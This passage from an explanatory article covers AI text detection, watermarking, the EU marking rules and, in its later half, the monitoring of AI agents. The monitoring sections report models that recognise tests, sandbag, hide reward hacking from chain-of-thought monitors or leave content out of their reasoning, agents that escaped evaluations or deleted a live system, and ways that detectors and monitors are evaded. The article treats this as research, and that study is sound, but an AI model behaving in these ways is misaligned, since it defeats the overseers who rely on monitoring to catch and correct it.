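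A false positive in a laboratory test is only recorded as an error, but this writer's reputation suffered as soon as the score became public, and it may not recover even if the writer is eventually cleared. Researchers also know who wrote each text in their tests, whereas a prize committee may never find out, even if it reads the author's notes and earlier drafts.

Scientific conferences at first avoided relying on detectors. The International Conference on Machine Learning banned papers with text generated entirely by a language model in 2023, but its organizers chose not to screen submissions automatically and investigated only reported cases. Two years later, Pangram, a company that sells AI detection tools, scanned the peer reviews for another large conference, ICLR 2026, and classified about 21% of them as fully AI-written. Nobody independently established who had written each review,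 but even a substantial error rate would not have explained such a large number. After the scan, the organizers said they would use automated tools to look for violations of their rules.

### Surveys of the web and of books

Surveys are a better use for detectors than accusations, because a researcher can correct a total without knowing which individual verdicts were wrong. Suppose a detector flags a share r of all pages. If it catches a share d of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share of AI pages is

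(r − f) / (d − f).

For example, if a detector catches 72% of AI pages, wrongly flags 8% of human ones and flags 24% of all pages, then 25% of the pages contain AI text. A teacher can't correct for the detector's errors this way with a single student.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applies a more elaborate version of this method to 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English. It was close to 30% on .com addresses and about 6% on government and university ones. Growth sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that.

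To measure false positives, the researchers used pages collected before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text. They also checked a sample of 20,100 of these pages with Pangram 4, which flagged two. A free detector from the same company flagged 1,593 pages in the sample, or about 8%. Pangram 4 found no AI writing in those 1,593, so the free detector's flags were almost certainly errors. People who read that "Pangram" flagged a text therefore need to know which version.

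Two errors in 20,100 pages is a rate of about 0.01%. This is strong evidence because the pages came from the ordinary web rather than a curated test collection. The check can't show how the detector treats writing by people who have picked up a model's habits since 2022. It also can't measure how often the detector misses AI text, because the old pages contained almost none.

The findings for books are similar. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. More than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-generated in 20% of the novels, and a smaller share did in another 17%. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Novels with a large amount of AI text earned 12% of sales in the period around their release, but their share of the sample's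 quarterly sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

Unlike controlled tests, these surveys provide evidence about how people behave. Humanizers are cheap and easy to find, but much commercial writing still contains recognizable AI text. Many authors and website owners evidently don't bother to disguise it, perhaps because no one penalizes them. Students who could be expelled for using AI have a much stronger reason to disguise it.

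The surveys miss well-disguised AI text. In the example above, suppose disguise had cut the detector's real catch rate from 72% to 40% without anyone noticing. If the detector still flagged 24% of pages, half of all pages would contain AI text. The web survey uses texts of known origin to correct for misses, but it can't correct for a disguise that those texts don't include. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* also cites the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of new English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Publishers may have stopped adopting AI, or detectors may have been catching less of it, and the flags alone can't show which.

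Antivirus companies could learn of their misses more easily than developers of AI detectors can. A virus that a scanner missed went on spreading or destroyed someone's data, so a victim eventually noticed and sent in a sample. A disguised essay does nothing after it gets past a detector, so the teacher grades it and the developer never learns of the miss. Some wrongful accusations also stay hidden, because a student who accepts a penalty instead of appealing leaves a record that looks just like a correct detection.

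### How signed metadata works

Besides watermarks, companies use signed notes like the ones Anthropic attaches to Claude's image files. The usual standard for such notes is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media organizations. It works as follows:

1. The program that makes an image writes a short record of which tool made it and, often, when.
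2. It calculates a fingerprint of the image, a number that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and fingerprint together with a secret key.
4. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails.

A signed note is hard to forge but easy to lose, since many websites drop metadata when a user uploads a picture. The note also doesn't always mean AI was involved, because camera makers and news organizations use the same standard to certify real photographs. That may be the standard's most durable use, because photographers want to keep the note, while someone passing off an AI image would want to remove it.

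OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added Google's SynthID watermark to images on May 19, 2026, because a watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. The metadata, however, can hold more information than the watermark. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio on July 31 and announced on October 5 that it was expanding the work to text in the European Union.

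OpenAI had developed a text watermark years earlier but did not release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival did not. No company wanted to lose users by watermarking first. A law that binds all of them removes much of this disadvantage, and both OpenAI and Anthropic give the law as their reason for marking text.

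In August 2026, Anthropic described text watermarks as a plan for future Claude models. By early December, it listed 19 models that supported them, including some released long before the law took effect. The watermarks apply worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to limit them to one region. They contain nothing that identifies a user or a conversation.

### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to put machine-readable marks on the outputs, so that others can detect that AI generated or altered them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the limits of each kind of content. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation signed on July 8 gave providers of systems already on the market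 until December 2 to comply.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers are exempt from marking source code, very short strings of characters and the results of standard editing. Watermarks work worst on code and very short texts. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Machine-readable marks and labels that readers can see fall under separate rules. Organizations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must label it clearly, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls and takes responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without telling its readers if an editor has checked it, though someone with the right detector might still find the watermark.

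The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and other organizations have signed. Since no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements, signatories must generally mark images, audio, video and document files with at least signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Texts shorter than 200 tokens, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) gives as roughly 150 words, need no mark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told the news site Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in texts below that length.

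The code also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, because watermarks are less reliable in text than in images. The restriction also keeps evaders from testing their rewrites against the detectors. Image watermarks don't have this protection. OpenAI's image checker is open to everyone, so it helps forgers as much as it helps honest readers.

The law's weakest point is probably the word "robust". Until recognized benchmarks exist, signatories may use their own documented tests, which the authorities can review, to show that their marks meet the requirements. Independent researchers have found that a thorough paraphrase removes most word-based watermarks, but the law's allowance for technical feasibility could let such marks comply anyway. The European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, but new humanizers appear much more often.

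### When no mark is found

If OpenAI's checker finds no mark in an image, the result is inconclusive. OpenAI explains that the image may be older than the marks, or someone may have removed the metadata or damaged the watermark. Anthropic gives similar reasons for text. For instance, someone may have translated the passage or mixed it with other writing.

A missing mark is weak evidence of human authorship, and its strength depends on how much AI text carries a mark that the detector can find. Suppose 30 of 100 essays are by AI and half of those have a detectable mark. Of the 85 essays without one, 15 are by AI, so finding no mark lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written only from 30% to about 18%. If students who want to cheat choose models that don't mark their text, the chance hardly falls.

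A missing mark could mislead people more as marking becomes common. Uuk summarizes a Politico article in which Ashley Casovan, of the professional association IAPP, predicts that people will move from making an educated guess about an image to looking for a verified symbol. Someone used to seeing that symbol on AI pictures may assume that a picture without it is real. Antivirus users faced the same risk when a scanner reported that a disk was clean, because the scanner could detect only the viruses it recognized.

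### Writing so as not to look like a machine

Readers without a detector often rely on telltale phrases. Anthropic mentions two patterns in AI writing, the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Other people look for em dashes. Human writers used all of these surface features first, and a person who avoids them gives up a good word or punctuation mark to escape suspicion.

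Evidence about how many honest writers change their prose to avoid being mistaken for AI is mostly anecdotal, but word counts show that published writing can change quickly once a word is associated with AI. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common in research abstracts soon after people identified it in early 2024 as a favorite of ChatGPT. "Significant", which models also favor but which attracted less attention, kept becoming more common. Authors who used AI may have been deleting "delve", honest authors may have been avoiding it, and newer models may have used it less. Whatever the mix of causes, the word lost much of its value as a clue within months of becoming well known. The search patterns printed in Virus Bulletin had the same weakness, but nobody had to rewrite an innocent program to avoid matching one.

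### Drafts as evidence of authorship

Writing an essay leaves traces that the finished text doesn't contain. Many word processors keep a version history that shows when each passage appeared and what the author deleted or moved. The history of an essay written over six weeks usually includes false starts, while an essay pasted from a chatbot may appear all at once. For authorship, version history is the closest equivalent to the behavioral evidence that antivirus makers collect by watching a program run.

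Students already use such records to defend themselves. The New York Times reported in May 2025 on a student at the University of Houston–Downtown who received a zero after Turnitin's detector flagged an assignment. Nobody could explain the score to her, and she had to answer it with 15 pages of timestamped screenshots and notes before the university restored her grade. For a later assignment, she recorded her screen for 93 minutes as she wrote.

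Goldbach wants universities to grade the drafting process along with the result, and argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake a history of thought. Goldbach's company, Mentafy, sells software for documenting how students write, so the argument also promotes its product. Grading drafts has merit as teaching, because an instructor who reads a confused second draft can help while there is still time, but the claim that a tool can't fake the history behind a text is already out of date.

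*AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of autotypers, tools that gradually enter a finished text into a document and imitate the corrections a person makes while writing. Some companies sell tools both for checking students' work and for producing it with AI. Grammarly offers teachers a checker that examines a document's history, but the same app can generate text and rewrite phrases that might trigger a detector. GPTZero began as a detector and can now also write a complete paper. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end."

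A student can fake an essay's writing history because the essay earns the same grade whether the history is real or invented. A polymorphic virus had to decrypt its body to spread, so its author couldn't skip or fake that step. The student also controls the computer that keeps the record, whereas antivirus companies ran suspect programs in simulated machines that the companies controlled. Even a genuine record shows only who typed the words, not where the ideas came from.

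Faking a revision history takes some effort. An autotyper can imitate the rhythm of typing, but a teacher who reads the drafts would also expect the argument to change and the student to be able to discuss the changes. A language model can write several drafts of an argument too, so this difficulty may not last. Requiring a history also puts some honest students at a disadvantage. Someone who drafts on paper, or in a program that saves only the latest version, has no revision history to show, and a missing history, like a missing watermark, doesn't prove whether a person or a model wrote the text.

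Schools can get firmer evidence by supervising the writing or holding an oral exam, because the student then no longer controls the record. Goldbach objects that oral exams favor people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Supervised writing has a similar drawback, since a two-hour essay doesn't test whether a student can research a question for six weeks.

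## Tests and field reports on monitoring AI agents

A student can fake an essay's history because the record is on the student's own computer, but a company that runs an AI agent can keep the record itself, logging each command as the agent issues it and stopping the agent if something looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

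### What a monitor can see

The most direct evidence of what an agent did is the tool call, the instruction a model writes to read a file, run a command or send a message. Other software has to carry out the instruction, so it can also log it. But a tool call doesn't always reveal its effect. If an agent runs a script called "cleanup", the tool-call log contains only the name, while the computer's own records show which files the script deleted and which addresses it contacted. Payments and orders also leave a record with a bank or supplier, which the agent usually can't alter.

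Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, may explain why an agent chose an action, which the other records rarely do.

A monitor can apply fixed rules to this evidence, such as a ban on payments above $500. It can also compare an action with the agent's normal activity and raise an alert when, for example, the agent logs in to the payroll system for the first time. A second model can also read the log and judge whether the agent is doing what its user asked. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this last method as typical, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. A reviewing model can handle situations that no rule covers, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a spending limit.

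### The same upload on two Fridays

Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues point out in *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) that an upload to a cloud folder can be a backup or a theft. Suppose a shop owner has an agent copy the customer list to a cloud folder every Friday. For 12 weeks each upload has been between 38 and 42 megabytes, and this Friday's is 41. But on Thursday a colleague made the folder public to share some photographs. The agent issues its usual command, which now publishes every customer's address.

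A fixed rule that allows uploads to the shop's own folders allows this upload. A comparison with normal activity also misses the leak, because the day, size and destination are all usual. So does a second model that reads only the agent's log, which shows nothing wrong. To catch the leak, the monitor would have to check who can open the folder.

The comparison can just as easily raise a false alarm. On a Tuesday, the owner asks for an extra full backup before replacing a laptop, and the agent uploads 400 megabytes. The comparison flags the upload because it comes on an unusual day and is ten times the usual size. A model that could read the owner's request would allow the upload.

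An upload is hard to interpret without knowing who requested it and who can read the result. A monitor needs access to private messages and account settings to get that information.

### Agents that nobody approved

A company can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied whether a company can find agents on a Windows computer that an employee has installed or written without permission. They looked for the presence of an agent rather than for misbehavior, since most such agents do only what their users want.

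Tests in November 2026 used 12 artificial agents. Most were short programs that kept a connection open to a real AI service and repeatedly ran a harmless command. They used invalid access keys, so no model answered them. For comparison, the researchers ran nine harmless tasks, such as downloading software packages. Three of these were "behavioral twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to services unrelated to AI. The researchers repeated everything five times on one laptop and tried four detectors. The table counts an item as flagged if a detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

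| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | The program name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioral rule | A script-running program with a secure web connection that also runs system commands | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioral rule | Any program that does both | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Behavior and other traces, plus the identity of the service | 12 | 0 |

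The test's design guaranteed that signatures would score zero, because the agents were homemade scripts with no product name to match. The same signature detector recognized the commercial AI tools installed on the laptop, so the result is not evidence against using signatures to find those tools.

Both behavioral rules missed two agents. One used a model on the same computer, so it made no outside connection, and the other controlled a web browser instead of running commands. The narrow rule also missed an agent that ran under an unfamiliar program name. The rules falsely flagged the three twins and a routine package installation. On the laptop itself, the broad rule flagged a real coding agent, but also a code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

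Canale and Soulis explain the false alarms with a simple argument. Let β(a) be everything a program a does, such as the commands it runs and the timing of its connections. If an agent a and an ordinary script b are behavioral twins, then β(a) = β(b). A detector f that considers only behavior must therefore give both the same verdict:

f(β(a)) = f(β(b)).

It either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. They acknowledge that real agents differ from real scripts in ways a better behavioral detector might use, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against these two simple rules than against behavioral detection in general.

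Agent Detector, the researchers' own program, avoids the problem by checking which service a program contacts. It combines a list of 184 entries for AI services with behavior, settings and installation records. The entries are in effect signatures of the service instead of the agent. An agent needs a model, which gives the defender something close to an invariant. But the list has to keep up with new services, and Canale and Soulis found errors in their own earlier versions.

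Agent Detector's perfect score in the table probably overstates how well it works, as the researchers acknowledge. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and the researchers had corrected the program after it failed on some of the same test cases. With so few agents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and from 43% to 95% for the narrow rule, so the test can't reliably rank them. Agent Detector also missed all three of the additional agents that the researchers ran to test its known limits. One used an unlisted intermediary to reach its model, one finished before the scan, and one ran inside a virtual machine.

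The program's success depends on when it scans. It scans once an hour, but in the main test it scanned within seconds of each agent's start. The researchers also scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked on and off, and the program found it 15 times. At that rate, at least one of eight hourly scans would find an agent that worked all day about 98% of the time, if the scans were independent. This estimate applies only to AI services with their own range of network addresses. Where a service shares its addresses with other websites, the program could identify a lasting connection for at most five minutes, so an hourly scan would have at most a one in 12 chance of identifying an agent that held one connection for an hour.

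Microsoft's security software now also looks for local agents. According to Canale and Soulis, it recognizes them from a list of products, so it would presumably miss homemade scripts, as their own signature detector did.

### Behaving well during the test

Companies test agents before release partly to decide how closely to monitor them. Aonzo and colleagues warn that such tests may not show how an agent will behave after release. Malware has long hidden its harmful behavior when it detects signs of a test environment, and an agent with tools can look for such signs too. It can read file names, check the time or notice that a supposed customer has no purchase history.

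They consider the problem plausible when an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings, and is under some pressure to appear safe. Training could create that pressure. If a developer keeps rewarding good behavior in similar tests, the model may learn to behave well in settings that look like tests. They don't claim that agents are malware or that any agent has a hidden plan.

The best-known example is a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agents". Researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a different year in the prompt, and this behavior survived standard safety training. The experiment showed that a model can pass its tests and still misbehave later, but it couldn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers had put the behavior there on purpose.

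Models can recognize tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), which Aonzo and colleagues cite, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model then available had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Aonzo and colleagues also cite work that found that simple probes of a model's internal activity can separate test prompts from real ones, and that this ability increases with model size.

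There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported on training that cut covert rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered its reasoning to strengthen that belief, it broke rules less often, and when they weakened the belief, it broke them more often. So some of the improvement came from recognizing the test, though probably not all of it.

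The most recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's report of December 2, 2026, which found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to an account in the Chinese press, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google now examines "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" when it assesses whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Deliberate underperformance is a particular worry in these tests because a model that does badly may get weaker safeguards.

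*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This result is welcome, but a model that recognized the temptation as a test could have behaved the same way, which makes good results harder to interpret.

### What Aonzo and colleagues recommend

Under one proposal, developers would begin by listing what an agent can observe about its evaluators and what it might gain by acting on that. They would then run the same task in several versions of the test environment and report the worst result instead of the average. Suppose an agent runs 100 times in each of four environments and breaks a rule in 0, 0, 1 and 7 of those runs. The average is 2%, which hides that something about the fourth environment probably matters. Chance could also produce a bad result, but if the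 true rate were 2% everywhere, fewer than one in 50 such four-environment tests would include a count of seven or more.

They also recommend "shadow executions", in which the agent works with realistic systems that don't carry out anything irreversible. For example, it can order a payment and receive a confirmation without any money moving. This is the closest equivalent to the antivirus maker's simulated computer, and it has a similar weakness. An agent that later checks the account balance may find that nothing has changed, so the simulation has to fake the balance too, and whatever the agent checks after that.

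Another recommendation is to treat an agent's attempts to examine its environment as a warning sign, and to limit them by giving it no more access than it needs. Limiting access is sound advice regardless of the risk of evasion. Such attempts seem less useful as a warning sign for agents than for malware, because a coding agent routinely has to look through folders, software versions and system settings to do its job.

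Finally, they want developers to repeat their audits at unpredictable times after release. An agent's ability to recognize tests is less of a problem for live monitoring than for a one-time evaluation. If an agent behaves well whenever it might be observed, and it might always be observed, then it behaves well in use. This fails if the agent can tell which of its actions nobody checks. An agent could also mistake a real system for a test and might then be careless with real data.

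### Written reasoning as a surface

Reading a model's reasoning can show whether it suspects a test, and has also exposed cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes an agent assigned to repair a small code repository. The agent's reasoning showed that it was reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by making the tests pass without fixing the fault. In the paper's experiments, from early 2025, a monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of such hacks, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

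Antivirus makers had nothing comparable to a model's written reasoning, since no virus came with an explanation of what it was about to do. But a polymorphic virus had to decrypt its body in order to run, whereas a model has to write down its reasoning only if the problem is too hard to solve otherwise. Models can now solve harder problems without doing so. According to 凤凰网, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of an agent's work. Still, the finding means that a model can now do a fair amount of planning without leaving any text for a monitor to read.

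The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models would leave content out unprompted. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

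Training can accidentally change a model's reasoning. In its October 2026 report, Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

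Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and the number rose by 26%, as the signs did. At the start it would have concealed about 11 hacks and mentioned 89. At the end it would have concealed about 46 of 126 hacks and mentioned 80. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while cheating increased. One that interpreted the reasoning would have done better, but it would still have missed four times as many hacks as before.

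Google also had a comparable run that hid the model's reasoning from the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training openly available models with a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behavior. Although this penalty is unrelated to honesty, the models learned to hack while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. Models trained without the penalty misbehaved more in other tests.

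Written reasoning is therefore partly a surface feature, since an agent can write different reasoning for the same action. The risk of missing bad behavior is greatest when the actions reveal little. If an agent recommends one of two similarly priced suppliers, the recommendation looks reasonable either way, and only the reasoning might show that the agent ignored a safety complaint. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

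Developers can also fail to notice that reasoning has become unreliable. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, a fall in alerts could reflect less misbehavior or developers' reduced ability to detect it.

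### Misuse that appears only as a pattern

AI companies also monitor their customers, and this monitoring shows most clearly the advantage of watching conduct over time. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers divided the attack into small tasks that each looked like routine technical work, and claimed to be testing security for a legitimate company. A filter that judged one request at a time had little evidence of the intrusion, which was evident from the sequence of requests.

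Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and took ten days to map its full extent, banning accounts as it found them. An agent that makes several requests per second can do a lot in ten days.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same product to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. The company banned the accounts and then built a classifier to detect that kind of activity.

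OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. Like the counts that security vendors publish, this figure includes only what the company found.

Some researchers want outsiders to watch for dangerous agents as well. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 traces that an agent operating outside human control might leave. They rate an inhuman pace of work as a weak sign, because an agent can easily slow down. The experts considered it a stronger sign when an agent does far more than a task requires or applies great sophistication to a trivial goal. Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Like Agent Detector, this approach exploits an agent's dependence on a model. None of these methods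 has been tested on a real case, and Bollinger and colleagues concede that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time.

### Laboratories and their own agents

AI companies are best placed to observe the agents their own staff use. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs, and a small team could read every alert. By contrast, Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4% per action would mean wrongly blocking 40,000 of every 10 million harmless actions.

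Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from nine misses among 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even so, Anthropic discloses more than most companies. Measuring a miss rate requires a set of known bad actions, and the only ones available are those that somebody caught or that researchers made up.

Delay matters more in monitoring agents than in most text detection. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix. By their account, the agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Reviewing the run afterward could have revealed the cause of the outage but not prevented it. A fixed rule requiring a person's approval before deleting a live system would have been enough to prevent it, without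 any need to judge the agent's intent.

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, writes that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, but argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. AISI says one recent incident happened during its own testing, so specialists in monitoring had evidently not foreseen everything their agents might do.

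### Treating a model as an insider

In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Companies have long taken precautions against insiders, such as giving employees only the access they need, keeping logs, and requiring a second person to approve large payments.

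This seems a better model for agents than the virus scanner, because an agent, like an employee, has legitimate work and access. A spending limit also works equally well whether a harmful action comes from an error, a hijacking or a flaw in training, so the approach doesn't depend on identifying the cause.

Comparing activity with what is normal may work less well for agents than for people. An employee's habits may change little for years, but a company may replace the model behind an agent every few months, and the new model may use different commands for the same work. Each replacement then either sets off false alarms or forces the company to relearn what is normal. The same model may also run in thousands of copies, so a fault in one can appear in all of them at once.

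Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators read the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. An approval step protects a company only if someone reads the request before approving it.

### The cost in privacy

A program that monitors an AI agent also collects information about the person using it. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to record the names of tools and never the content of files or messages, but they warn that an hourly record of active tools adds up to a timeline of when each employee works with an agent. They think employers should expect to carry out a formal assessment of the risk to staff under European data protection law before installing such a program. In France, employers with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council, which represents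 staff.

The program shows employees a notice they must acknowledge but never blocks anything. According to Microsoft's guidance for its own discovery feature, scans run silently and "end users are not notified or affected." Silent scans avoid interrupting people over false alarms, but employees can't start following a rule they don't know about.

A monitor that reads prompts and reasoning intrudes on privacy much more than one that records tool names. In the shop owner's case, a monitor could clear the Tuesday upload only by reading the owner's messages. The same problem arises on a larger scale when AI companies store conversations to look for misuse across them. The European Union's AI Office has encouraged some analysis of this kind. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the office told AI companies that their monitoring after release can include studying how people use a model and how the model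 behaves in use.
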